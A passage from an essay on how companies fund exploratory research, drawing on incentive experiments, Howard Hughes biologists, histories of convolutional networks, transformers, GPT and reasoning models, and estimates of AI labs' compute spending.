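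The contract pays nothing for early success and a lot for success that lasts. Someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. The later reward is essential because a bonus for failure alone would mostly attract people who wanted to do nothing.

Three further results concern how a company treats its staff over time. The company has to commit in advance to the later reward, because in some cases no series of one-period contracts will make exploration worthwhile for the employee. It also has to tell employees how they are doing, so they know when to drop an idea. The threat of dismissal discourages idleness but also pushes employees toward the known method, and Manso shows that a company may do best to keep an employee it would otherwise be cheaper to dismiss.

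Manso mentions that Bank of America used 25 branches to test new services and gave the team in charge a target failure rate of 30%. In the first year only 10% of the tests failed. The team's leader explained that they were still trying to win over the rest of the bank: "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted." The team evidently cared more about being accepted than about meeting the official target.

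Bell Labs ranked its staff every year, which would seem to reward short-term results and discourage risky research. But managers adjusted pay only gradually, so a single bad year presumably cost a researcher little. Kelly's refusal to put research on a schedule is closer to what Manso recommends.

### A lemonade stand in the laboratory

Experimenters can test the model's predictions by assigning pay schemes at random. For *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) recruited 379 people, mainly through a Harvard Business School laboratory, to run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods. In each period, participants chose a location, a price, a color, and the amounts of lemon and sugar, from more than six million possible combinations.

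Every participant received a letter in which the previous manager described a decent strategy for the business district and admitted to never having tried the other locations. The best location was the school, but only with a very different recipe and a lower price. A participant who moved there without changing the product would do badly, so a participant had to experiment for a while to learn that the move was worthwhile.

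The basic comparison used three pay schemes, with around 50 people in each. (The experiment's currency was the franc, worth one US cent.)

| Pay scheme | Ended at the best location | Tried other locations in periods 1–10 | Average profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage of 50 francs per period | 60% | 60% of choices | 102 francs |
| Half of all profits | 40% | 51% of choices | 96 francs |
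| Half of profits from periods 11–20 only | More than 80% | 82% of choices | 111 francs |

People who earned a share of profits from the start mostly adjusted the old recipe. Those on a fixed wage could explore without losing pay but put less effort into it. They spent an average of 24 seconds on each decision, compared with about 30 in the other groups, and fewer of them kept careful notes. Those whose pay started in period 11 worked hard in the first ten periods because what they learned would earn them money later.

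Ederer and Manso then told another group, also on the delayed scheme, that the experiment would end early for anyone who earned less than 800 francs in the first ten periods. Among those who met this threshold, only 45% finished at the best location. Promising 250 francs to anyone dismissed raised the share to 65%. This is fairly direct evidence that people explore less when an early failure can end their job, though the size of the effect depends on the threshold, which participants could reach safely here by following the old manager's advice.

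People may have taken the delayed scheme as a hint that exploring was wise. In a further test, participants saw both the immediate and the delayed profit-sharing schemes, then rolled a die to find out which one they would get. The gap remained, with 69% of the delayed group finishing at the best location, compared with 39% of the immediate group.

A second experiment, with 30 people at the University of California, Los Angeles, shows that the delayed scheme is not always better for the employer. Participants chose between staying at home, a mountain with a 50% chance of gold, and an unfamiliar mountain that either always had gold or never did. When the unfamiliar mountain had a 35% chance of having gold, 24 of the 30 tried it first under delayed pay and nine did under immediate pay. The employer earned slightly more from the delayed scheme, about 91 units against 87. When the chance was 5%,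 the employer earned less from the delayed scheme, about 59 units against 76. Most people on delayed pay sensibly skipped the unfamiliar mountain, but they then had no reason to try the 50% mountain in the first period.

Random assignment makes these results good evidence about how pay affects a person's willingness to experiment, but they are much weaker evidence about AI companies. Participants earned about $24 for an hour at a computer, whereas AI researchers have careers and also care about reputation, shares in the company and access to compute. The lemonade stand also had no rivals and no copying, and the business district offered little further improvement. In the earlier example's terms, Ederer and Manso tested something like q, for a person instead of a company, and left out leakage and reliable scaling. Their results can help a company that has already decided to explore, but not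 one that is still deciding whether to.

### Biologists with long grants and short ones

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to support three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi spent most of the money on it anyway, and shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if the project had not worked in time. Gordon Teal similarly grew crystals at Bell Labs without authorization, and both cases are famous because the gamble succeeded.

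*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009; final version 2011) studied 73 biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, appointed between 1993 and 1995. The institute supports people instead of specified projects. It usually appointed them for five years, reviewed them leniently the first time, and kept funding them for two years if it decided not to renew. A typical NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for a defined project, and was hard to renew without results.

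The comparison group was 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but still relied mainly on ordinary grants. At the start, the Howard Hughes scientists had already published an average of 8.5 papers in the most-cited 1% for their year, against 3.7 for the prize winners. The economists therefore dropped people with no close counterpart in the other group, which left 69 Howard Hughes scientists and 348 prize winners. They also gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the Howard Hughes scientists, and compared how each group's output changed.

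By the study's preferred estimates, a Howard Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and the number in the top 5% by 55%, and nearly doubled the number in the top 1%. The appointed scientists also worked on newer topics and changed direction more.

Failures increased too. Azoulay and colleagues counted a paper as a flop if it ranked below the least-cited paper its author had published before the appointment, allowing for the paper's age. The Howard Hughes scientists published 35% more of these. An increase in both hits and flops fits with scientists taking bigger risks, and is harder to explain if the institute had simply picked better scientists. Selection could still explain it, since the committee may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something bold. The estimate for papers in the bottom quarter for citations was also higher, but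 there were too few of those papers to be sure of an increase.

The writer of the blog Nintil thinks the effect may be too large to be true, and doubts that the model would work beyond a small elite. Azoulay and colleagues share the second doubt. They also concede that the Howard Hughes scientists had generous research budgets and did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. Some of the difference may come from money, or from the talented students who joined these laboratories, rather than from freedom to fail.

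These biologists are more like AI researchers than the lemonade sellers are, because they were experts who worked for years on problems nobody knew how to solve. The results make it plausible that a company could get bolder research by offering similar terms. But the institute is a charity, so it needed no revenue from the discoveries and lost nothing when other laboratories used them. A frontier lab would have to recover its costs before rivals caught up, and we can't tell from the study whether it could.

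Another problem is that the two groups' output began to diverge only four or five years after the appointments, which is about as long as all of what Sutskever calls the age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. An AI company that judged an exploratory team after two years would probably learn little about whether it was working.

### Separate units under one management

Explorers are awkward to manage by the same rules as everyone else if they need later rewards and more tolerance of failure. Michael Tushman and Charles O'Reilly proposed in 1996 that a company put exploration and exploitation in separate units, each with its own staff, methods and culture, under senior managers responsible for both. They call such a company "ambidextrous". According to Binns and Tushman, the exploratory unit differs from a spinout because it keeps chosen links to the main business and can draw on its resources.

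In *The Ambidextrous Organization*, O'Reilly and Tushman examined 35 attempts at breakthrough products in 15 business units. Fifteen of the projects used the ambidextrous structure, and more than 90% of those met their goals. Seven ran inside the normal departments, and about a quarter of those succeeded. The other 13 were run by teams drawn from several departments or by independent groups without support from senior managers, and none succeeded. Eight projects switched to the ambidextrous structure partway through, and seven of them improved substantially.

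These differences are too large to dismiss, but the companies chose their own structures. Managers may have given a project its own unit and representation in senior management because they already believed in it. The researchers also counted practical learning as success, which leaves some room for judgment.

Their account of the newspaper *USA Today* shows how the units can fail to cooperate. In 1995 the publisher, Tom Curley, set up an online news service on a separate floor with mostly outside staff. It made a small profit but grew slowly. The newspaper's executives saw it as a competitor and shared little with it, and it ran short of cash and lost staff. In 2000 Curley kept the units separate but changed who ran them and had their heads meet every day to share stories. He tied executives' bonuses to the combined results of the newspaper, the website and a new television service, and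 dismissed 40% of the executive team. The website became profitable enough to help the company through the collapse of internet stocks, but only after Curley had forced these changes through.

The main alternative is to have the same unit do both kinds of work. Hill, in *Organizational Ambidexterity*, calls this "contextual" ambidexterity, in contrast to "structural" ambidexterity, which uses separate units. It avoids handing results from one group to another. But people who split their time face the problem that March described, because exploitation gives quicker and clearer rewards.

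Kelly's Bell Labs was an early example of the structural kind. Systems engineers and branch laboratories at factories linked its researchers to the rest of the company. A good result could still stall between the two, as Atalla and Kahng's field-effect transistor did.

Moving results out of a separate unit may be even harder in AI. O'Reilly and Tushman found that separate units had an advantage except when the new product was a direct substitute for an existing one, in which case projects inside normal departments did just as well. A new way of training models would usually be a direct substitute. The people who would have to adopt it already run the current method, know its faults, and have the equipment to test a replacement at full size. A separate exploratory team would have to persuade them to risk an expensive final training run on something that had worked only on small models.

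## Project histories of the main AI methods

A team with a promising result on small models has to persuade somebody to pay for a large one. The histories of AI methods show how these attempts have gone and how much the early results cost. Four methods are documented well enough to be useful: convolutional networks, the transformer, OpenAI's GPT series and reasoning models. Much of the early work on convolutional networks took place at Bell Labs.

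### Convolutional networks at Bell Labs

In 1984, the year AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, two managers of chip research at Bell Labs founded a department at Holmdel to build neural networks in silicon. The old 1% license fee had ended, and Robert Lucky, then an executive there, later said that "the blue sky thinking" went with it. Law quotes him in *Bell Labs and the ‘neural’ network, 1986–1996*, a history of the department. The group could explore, but it had good reason to look for customers early.

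Yann LeCun joined Bell Labs in October 1988 and brought the main idea with him. He told Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* that neural networks had fascinated him since he was an engineering student in France around 1980, when hardly anyone in the West worked on them. He wrote most of his software before he arrived, first with a student, Léon Bottou, and then as a postdoc under Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto. The lab gave him a big computer and about 7,000 images of handwritten digits from the mail.

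A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detector at many positions in an image. Suppose it tests for a pattern at 64 places in a 16-by-16-pixel image. If each place had its own detector connected to every pixel, the training program would have to set 64 × 256 = 16,384 numbers. Sharing one 5-by-5-pixel detector across all 64 places reduces this to 25. The network can then learn from far fewer examples and more reliably recognize a digit that is slightly off center.

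LeCun says that within two months he had beaten everyone else's results on these digits. By Law's figures, LeCun's first network misread 5% of digits, compared with 6% for an earlier system from the same department and about 2.5% for people. A 1990 version lowered the error rate to 3.4%. Training the first network took about three days on one workstation.

Development groups at Bell Labs noticed the results and asked to build products with them. By the mid-1990s, AT&T's subsidiary NCR was selling machines that read the amounts on checks, and LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) reported that the system read several million checks a day. Reading the mail was harder. In 1993 a Bell Labs researcher said the computer could read about three-quarters of handwritten ZIP codes and passed the rest to people.

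AT&T's 1996 split ended the project. LeCun stayed with AT&T, the engineers who made the products went to Lucent, and NCR became a separate company and took the patents. LeCun says nobody at NCR knew what a convolutional network was. He then spent about five years working on ways to compress scanned documents, and returned to neural networks only after he left AT&T in 2002.

Other researchers could have taken up the published method, but few did until 2012, when Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever won an image-recognition contest with a convolutional network called AlexNet. LeCun blames fashion for the delay, saying that researchers preferred methods with tidier theory, including one that his Bell Labs colleagues had helped invent. In 2011 he submitted a paper to the main computer vision conference. It reported state-of-the-art results from a network 50 times faster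 than its nearest competitor, but all three reviewers were scathing. Sutskever, speaking to Patel about the 1990s in general, blamed a lack of compute, which limited people with good ideas to demonstrations too small to convince anyone.

LeCun's rejection letter is good evidence of prejudice, but compute probably explains more of the delay in adopting neural networks. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million labeled photographs, while the 1989 network had fewer than 10,000 parameters. Nobody could have trained AlexNet in 1996. The field switched to neural networks within about two years of AlexNet's result. Google hired the AlexNet team and Facebook hired LeCun. These companies gained the most from the idea, and neither existed when Bell Labs paid for the research.

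### The transformer

Google's researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation. The best translation systems of 2016 used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. Each step needs the result of the one before, so a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once is idle much of the time. Academics in Montreal had already added "attention", which lets the network draw on any word in the sentence directly, but nearly everyone still combined it with recurrence.

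Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence. For every word, their network computes three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. The new representation of a word is a weighted average of all the values,

Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ, with wⱼ proportional to exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

so words whose keys match the query count for more. Here d is the length of the query and key lists, and dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing too large. A recurrent layer needs n steps in sequence for a sentence of n words, and about n × D² operations, where D is the length of the list that represents each word. Attention needs about n² × D operations and can do them all at once. For a 50-word sentence with D = 512, that is a tenth of the operations and one step instead of 50.

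According to a footnote in "Attention Is All You Need", Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with attention, Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models, and Noam Shazeer worked out much of the attention mechanism. Shazeer told The Batch, in *AI Transformed*, that he joined after hearing colleagues in the hallway discuss the idea. Admirers of Bell Labs credit its corridors with meetings like this. The eight researchers chose the problem themselves, but it was one that Google's translation business had.

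The work took about a year. The larger model trained for 3.5 days on one machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs), and the smaller one for 12 hours. In English-to-German translation, the larger model scored 28.4 on a standard measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier result, from several models combined, was 26.4 and took more than three times the compute. Uszkoreit (2017) announced the design in *Transformer*, a post on Google's research blog, and recommended it because it translated better, needed less computation and suited modern chips better.

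Rivals could copy the transformer design as soon as they had read the paper. Within a year, a team mostly from Facebook had matched the original model's English-German translation accuracy with under five hours of training on eight GPUs, and set a new record with 85 minutes on 128 (Ott, Edunov and colleagues, 2018, *Scaling Neural Machine Translation*). OpenAI released its first transformer language model the same month that the Facebook team's paper came out.

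Google profited from transformers by using them in its translation and search products, but all eight authors had left by 2023. Most of them left to start companies, and Łukasz Kaiser went to OpenAI. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a deal with Shazeer's start-up that brought him back.

### GPT and the case for scaling

OpenAI's GPT series began with a side result. In 2017 Alec Radford, a researcher there, trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, and found that one of its units tracked whether a review was favorable, although nobody had trained it to do that. When the transformer paper came out, Radford and a few colleagues switched to transformers. The first GPT, in June 2018, had 117 million parameters and trained for a month on eight GPUs. GPT-2 followed in 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 in 2020 with 175 billion.

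Radford chose the experiments, and OpenAI's leaders decided to keep funding larger ones. Noam Brown, who joined OpenAI later, says in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* that most researchers overlooked the approach because they were excited about programs that learned games from scratch. OpenAI had also pursued other approaches. In the same interview, Ilge Akkaya recalls that she joined its robotics team because she thought robots were the way forward.

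GPT-3 was a large purchase, and OpenAI had research to justify it. Kaplan and colleagues had published their scaling law four months earlier. The law also told developers how to divide a budget between a bigger model and more text, and on this point it was wrong. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and got a different answer:

- 2020: best model size grows as C^0.73
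- 2022: best model size grows as C^0.5

With 100 times the compute, the 2020 rule makes the model 29 times larger and uses only 3.5 times as much text, while the 2022 rule increases both tenfold. The rules differ partly because the 2020 experiments used one training schedule for runs of every length. DeepMind tested its rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with roughly as much compute as it had used for an earlier model with 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text and did better on nearly every test.

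For two years, companies had been building models that were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. Scaling was a low-risk investment only because researchers had measured how the method behaved and then corrected their first measurements. A company that cut all its research to pay for computers would have kept making its models bigger when it should have trained them on more text.

OpenAI described GPT-3's design openly, but rivals took longer to match it than they had taken to match the transformer. The Israeli company AI21 released a model of similar size after 15 months, and Meta published one after two years. Money was probably the main obstacle, along with doubt that such a large model was worth building. Some of the staff behind GPT-3 and the scaling law, including Kaplan, left to found Anthropic in 2021. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, OpenAI and its investor Microsoft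 profited most at first.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, on September 12, 2024. Metz (2024) reported that it could solve multi-step problems in mathematics and coding because it spent more time computing each answer.

The work that led to o1 began in an OpenAI team called MathGen. Hunter Lightman joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on the team, which was trying to get models to solve high school math competition problems, according to TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you*. TechCrunch dates the breakthrough behind o1 to 2023. Lightman told Sequoia that a model trained with a more general form of reinforcement learning outscored all the specialized systems his colleagues had built for mathematics. The model also detected that it was stuck, went back and tried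 another route, which he had not expected from a language model.

Brown says in the same interview that years of research went into o1, that a lot of it didn't pan out, and that OpenAI's leaders kept investing despite the setbacks. This is close to what Manso's model recommends. However, Brown and his colleagues were speaking soon after a success, to a firm that has invested in OpenAI. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* that Jerry Tworek, who also worked on o1 from its early days, has since left OpenAI to do riskier research than he thinks is possible there.

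OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users and published no recipe. The Chinese company DeepSeek nevertheless released a preview of a similar model ten weeks later, and on January 20, 2025, just over four months after o1, it released DeepSeek-R1 with a paper on how it worked. DeepSeek's program has the model write a group of answers to each problem, checks them automatically, and gives every answer the score

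(r − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four answers out of 16 are right, each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program trains the model on these scores and needs no value function. On a hard high school competition, a version trained this way alone improved from 16% to 71%.

DeepSeek said R1's extra training cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the final training run of the base model. Neither figure includes salaries or failed experiments. OpenAI has not published the cost of o1.

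Part of what looks like copying in DeepSeek's R1 was parallel work, much like Mataré and Welker's transistor. DeepSeek had published the scoring method above in February 2024, seven months before o1. Even so, R1 is often cited as proof that secrecy keeps an AI company ahead for only a few months. Sutskever told Patel that a rival's release shows that something can be done, but not how to do it. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on output from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied having used OpenAI's reasoning examples, but said the web pages in its training data might include text written by other companies' models.

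Copying a model's answers is cheaper than rediscovering how to produce them. DeepSeek tried both on a smaller model with 32 billion parameters, which scored 47% on the same competition after its own reinforcement learning and 73% after training on R1's written solutions. By 2025 every frontier lab was working intensively on reasoning, according to Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, an interview with OpenAI's former research head Bob McGrew. OpenAI had earned some revenue from its lead, but customers also gained a lot because DeepSeek gave R1 away and charged little to run it.

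### How much compute a new idea needs

Sutskever used several of these cases to argue that a research company does not need the largest computers. AlexNet ran on two GPUs, no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64, and o1 was arguably not the most compute-heavy project of its day. Patel replied that people adopted the transformer over time because it kept working at larger scales, and that a company with 50 ideas and modest computers might not be able to tell which one was the next transformer. Sutskever agreed about the history but still thought his company had enough compute to convince itself and others, since its competitors spend much of theirs on serving customers and product features.

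Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, provides figures for a larger sample. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to know whether governments could slow AI research by limiting access to chips. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the arithmetic operations in the experiments of the paper that introduced it.

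| Innovation | Year | Operations in the original experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| FlashAttention (faster attention on GPUs) | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1 × 10²³ |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 4 × 10²³ |

About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nine needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although testing them could require many chips for a short time. So Sutskever is right that many useful ideas have taken little compute to demonstrate.

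They are getting more expensive, however. Excluding those nine, the compute behind an innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (margin of error 1.9 to 3.4), while the compute a dollar buys grew by a factor of only about 1.3. If the trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will need about 10²⁴ operations and around 1,000 H100s. Multi-token prediction, which used the most compute of any item on the list, already took roughly a tenth as much as the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3.

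Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each idea, and he warns that this leaves out failed attempts, earlier work and later validation at scale. Patel was asking about that later validation. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, nearly 8,000 times as many as all the experiments in the transformer paper, and nobody knew how useful the transformer was until someone had trained a model like GPT-3. Barnett also left out reinforcement learning and all unpublished work at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

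Reasoning models also weaken Sutskever's argument. R1's extra training was cheap only because DeepSeek already had a very capable model to apply it to. The same method did much less for the 32-billion-parameter model, and would presumably have done almost nothing for a model from 2018. Scaling a known method produced the starting point for this discovery, so a company that had put all its money into exploration could not have made the discovery. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alex Wei describes a similar dependence in a later project, whose core team of three relied on the groups that did OpenAI's pre-training, reinforcement learning and scaling.

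A small team can therefore come up with a method and often show that it works. Finding out how much the method matters usually takes a large company's computers or, as with convolutional networks, years of waiting for computers to get cheaper.

### Similarities to the transistor

The people who invented these methods had about as much freedom as Bardeen and Brattain. Managers had chosen the field or at least agreed to fund it, and researchers chose the experiments. Most of the work had a practical aim from the start, such as reading digits, translating sentences or solving mathematics problems. Surprises also mattered, such as Radford's sentiment unit and the model that revisited its own mistakes.

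New AI methods spread to rivals much faster than the transistor did. The transistor needed years of engineering before anyone could sell it widely, and licensees still had to learn to manufacture it. A new training method is mostly mathematics and software, so a competent rival with enough chips can use it within months of reading a paper, or hire one of its authors. In the two-period example, c, the value of a discovery after rivals copy it, is probably lower for a frontier lab than it was for AT&T. Google and OpenAI explored anyway, perhaps because a lead of a few months is worth a lot in a fast-moving market, or because in 2017 neither had much idea how valuable the work it published would be.

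Barnett's list gives limited support for the idea that universities could fill the gap if companies stopped exploring. He attributes 29 of the 36 innovations to industry and seven to academics. But the academic ones include an important one, FlashAttention, which almost every developer of large models adopted in some form.

All of these examples are successes, like the famous Bell Labs inventions and every entry on Barnett's list. The transformer paper compares its results with those of ByteNet and ConvS2S, designs from DeepMind and Facebook that addressed the same bottleneck in other ways and that few people use now. The transformer also beat a "mixture of experts" model that Shazeer had helped design, which sends each word through only a few parts of a large network. That idea looked like a failure in 2017, but DeepSeek built V3 on a version of it seven years later. The transformer was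 cheap to demonstrate, but the cost of finding it includes everything else Google's researchers tried, and nobody has published that total.

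## Spending figures and staff testimony from large AI labs

A few AI companies have disclosed enough to investors for outsiders to estimate how much they spend on computing for all research, including failures, and the small share that goes into the models they release. Current and former OpenAI staff disagree about which projects get the rest at their company.

### The cost of final training runs

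A final training run produces a released model, as distinct from the experiments before it. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI companies, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the cost of these runs at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai with each company's total spending on compute for research and development. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies, much smaller than OpenAI, that sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish their accounts.

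| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The OpenAI row comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate based on press reports of documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. Those documents, which included projections for the last quarter, put the year's spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and the total $5 billion. With three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share for final runs 8%.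 With no spreading, the share would be 12%, so the assumption has little effect on it.

Most of the $480 million is for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million. The top of all three, an unlikely combination, gives $1.2 billion, and final runs would still account for only about a quarter of the spending.

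For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu started from estimates of how many arithmetic operations each released model took to train, and converted them to dollars:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do in a second, and utilization is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. A run of 10²⁴ operations costs about $2.2 million if the chips have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴, run at 25% utilization and cost $2 an hour each. Denain and Wu assumed that utilization in pre-training was between about 15% and 35% and the price between $1.50 and $3, so the same run could cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values. Each time, they used the same utilization and price for every model, because whatever makes one estimate too high probably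 affects the others too.

Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. The article gives utilization as 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. The lower range would roughly triple the estimated cost of that stage of training.

MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, with a 90% range from 6% to 24%. This is a lower limit because Denain and Wu could not remove the experiments behind those models. Z.ai's true share may be lower than the table suggests because its research figure covers only computing services bought from other firms, not its own hardware.

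A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can see what worked for them. Denain and Wu found this effect at MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of collecting over 13 million exchanges with its Claude models to train on. They did not find it at Z.ai, whose share is close to OpenAI's. The data cover only three companies, and the error ranges are too wide to establish whether followers generally need fewer experiments.

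### What the other 90% pays for

All of these shares are measured in dollars. Chips are busy most of the time in a final run, while experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If an hour of chip time produced twice as many useful operations in a final run as in experiments, the final runs that took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending would account for about 17.5% of its operations. A government that tried to limit AI research by counting operations would therefore get a rather different picture from an investor reading the accounts.

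Denain and Wu use the word "exploration" for everything that comes before a final run, so the table doesn't prove that AI companies spend nine-tenths of their research compute on exploratory research. Their category includes small trial runs, the generation of synthetic data (text that one model writes to train another), and models that a company trained and never released. A lot of this is scaling a known method. For instance, the 400-odd models that DeepMind trained to correct the scaling law would all count as exploration.

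The error can also go the other way. The final training run of the first reasoning model counts as execution, even though it used an unproven method at a scale nobody had tried. The table would look the same whether exploratory research took 5% or 60% of OpenAI's research compute.

For the same reason, OpenAI's 90% is not comparable to the roughly 12% of Bell Labs' technical staff who worked in its research departments. Much of what OpenAI does before a final training run is closer to what Kelly called development than to research.

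The estimates are good evidence for the narrower claim that the price of a final training run greatly understates the cost of developing a new model.

### Anthropic's accounts

Denain and Wu hoped that more companies would sell shares and publish better figures, and Anthropic has since done so. Before that, Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 spending from press reports of the company's own projections: about $4.1 billion on research and development compute, $2.7 billion on inference (running models for customers), and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Epoch AI calls these estimates somewhat speculative. If they are right, research and development compute alone equaled about 90% of Anthropic's $4.5 billion revenue that year, whereas the Bell System spent 2.8% of its revenue on all research and development.

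Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before selling shares to the US public, appeared on October 26, 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. The figure does not separate research from serving customers, or exploratory work from scaling.

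If research still took 60% of compute, as Epoch AI estimated for 2025, Anthropic would have spent about $5.4 billion on it in those six months. The real share has probably fallen, because revenue was 14 times as high as a year before and serving customers takes chips.

The filing does show that the company has more room to take risks than before. Anthropic spent about $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026, according to the commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*. It also had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The ratio rose to just under 60 cents in the third quarter, when compute and infrastructure spending was nearly $10 billion, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, and revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Parekh.

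Anthropic's founders also have some protection from impatient shareholders. Under the structure in the filing, a company they control holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while a separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, chooses a majority of the directors. The stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly, but the same arrangement would let managers persist with research that investors disliked. It does not protect the company from rivals. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI faster, and the company expects to lose to competitors if it fails at this.

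Anthropic has come closer than most companies to publishing how it divides its compute internally. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs measure and report how they allocate compute. The company argued that compute is one of the easiest AI research inputs for outsiders to verify, and that its allocation shows where developers put their effort (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). In the week of July 13 to 20, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute, and research driven by AI systems used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

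These categories sort projects by subject and by who does the work, so they are not very useful for measuring exploration. A safety project, for example, can be a long shot or a routine test. A single week is also a short sample, because one large training run would lower every other share. Still, the exercise shows that a lab can label its compute by type of project and add up the results. *The Next Bell Labs* proposes a rule that 15% of computing hours go to exploration, which would require this kind of bookkeeping.

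### How OpenAI ranks its projects

In a December 2025 podcast interview, Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, described how the company divides its compute. Every month or two, Chen and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects and rank them. OpenAI had about 500 research staff at the time. Staff can see the priorities from the ranking and from how much compute each project gets. Chen said the hardest decisions are telling people that the company can't fund their project right now. He also said that work outside the priorities has to be "clearly number two".

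Chen also said that exploration takes more compute than training "the actual artifact". This matches Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and has the same ambiguity, since he didn't say what counts as exploration. His main example was OpenAI's decision, more than two years earlier, to work on reasoning when few people outside the company thought it worthwhile. But he also said that he and Pachocki had spent the previous six months strengthening pre-training, the most established method.

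How much exploration 300 projects amount to depends on the size of each. Suppose, for illustration, that ten main projects took 90% of a $5 billion research budget and the other 290 shared the rest equally. Each small project would have about $1.7 million a year. At Denain and Wu's prices, that buys a little under 10²⁴ operations, which is roughly what a typical new pre-training idea will need by 2028 if Barnett's trend continues. Each small project could then afford one decent test of an idea, but not the failed attempts before it or the larger runs that would show whether the idea mattered. If the money were divided less equally, many would have much less.

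The frequency of the reviews may be more of a problem. The biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute needed four or five years to pull ahead of their peers, and OpenAI's managers review a project thirty times in that period. Projects can survive these reviews, as the work on reasoning evidently did many times, but a researcher whose work might rank low next month has a good reason to choose something that will show results by then.

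### The dispute over research outside language models

Two months after that interview, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had moved resources from long-term research to the language models behind ChatGPT, and that senior staff were leaving as a result. The article, available in The Irish Times as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, draws on accounts from ten current and former employees.

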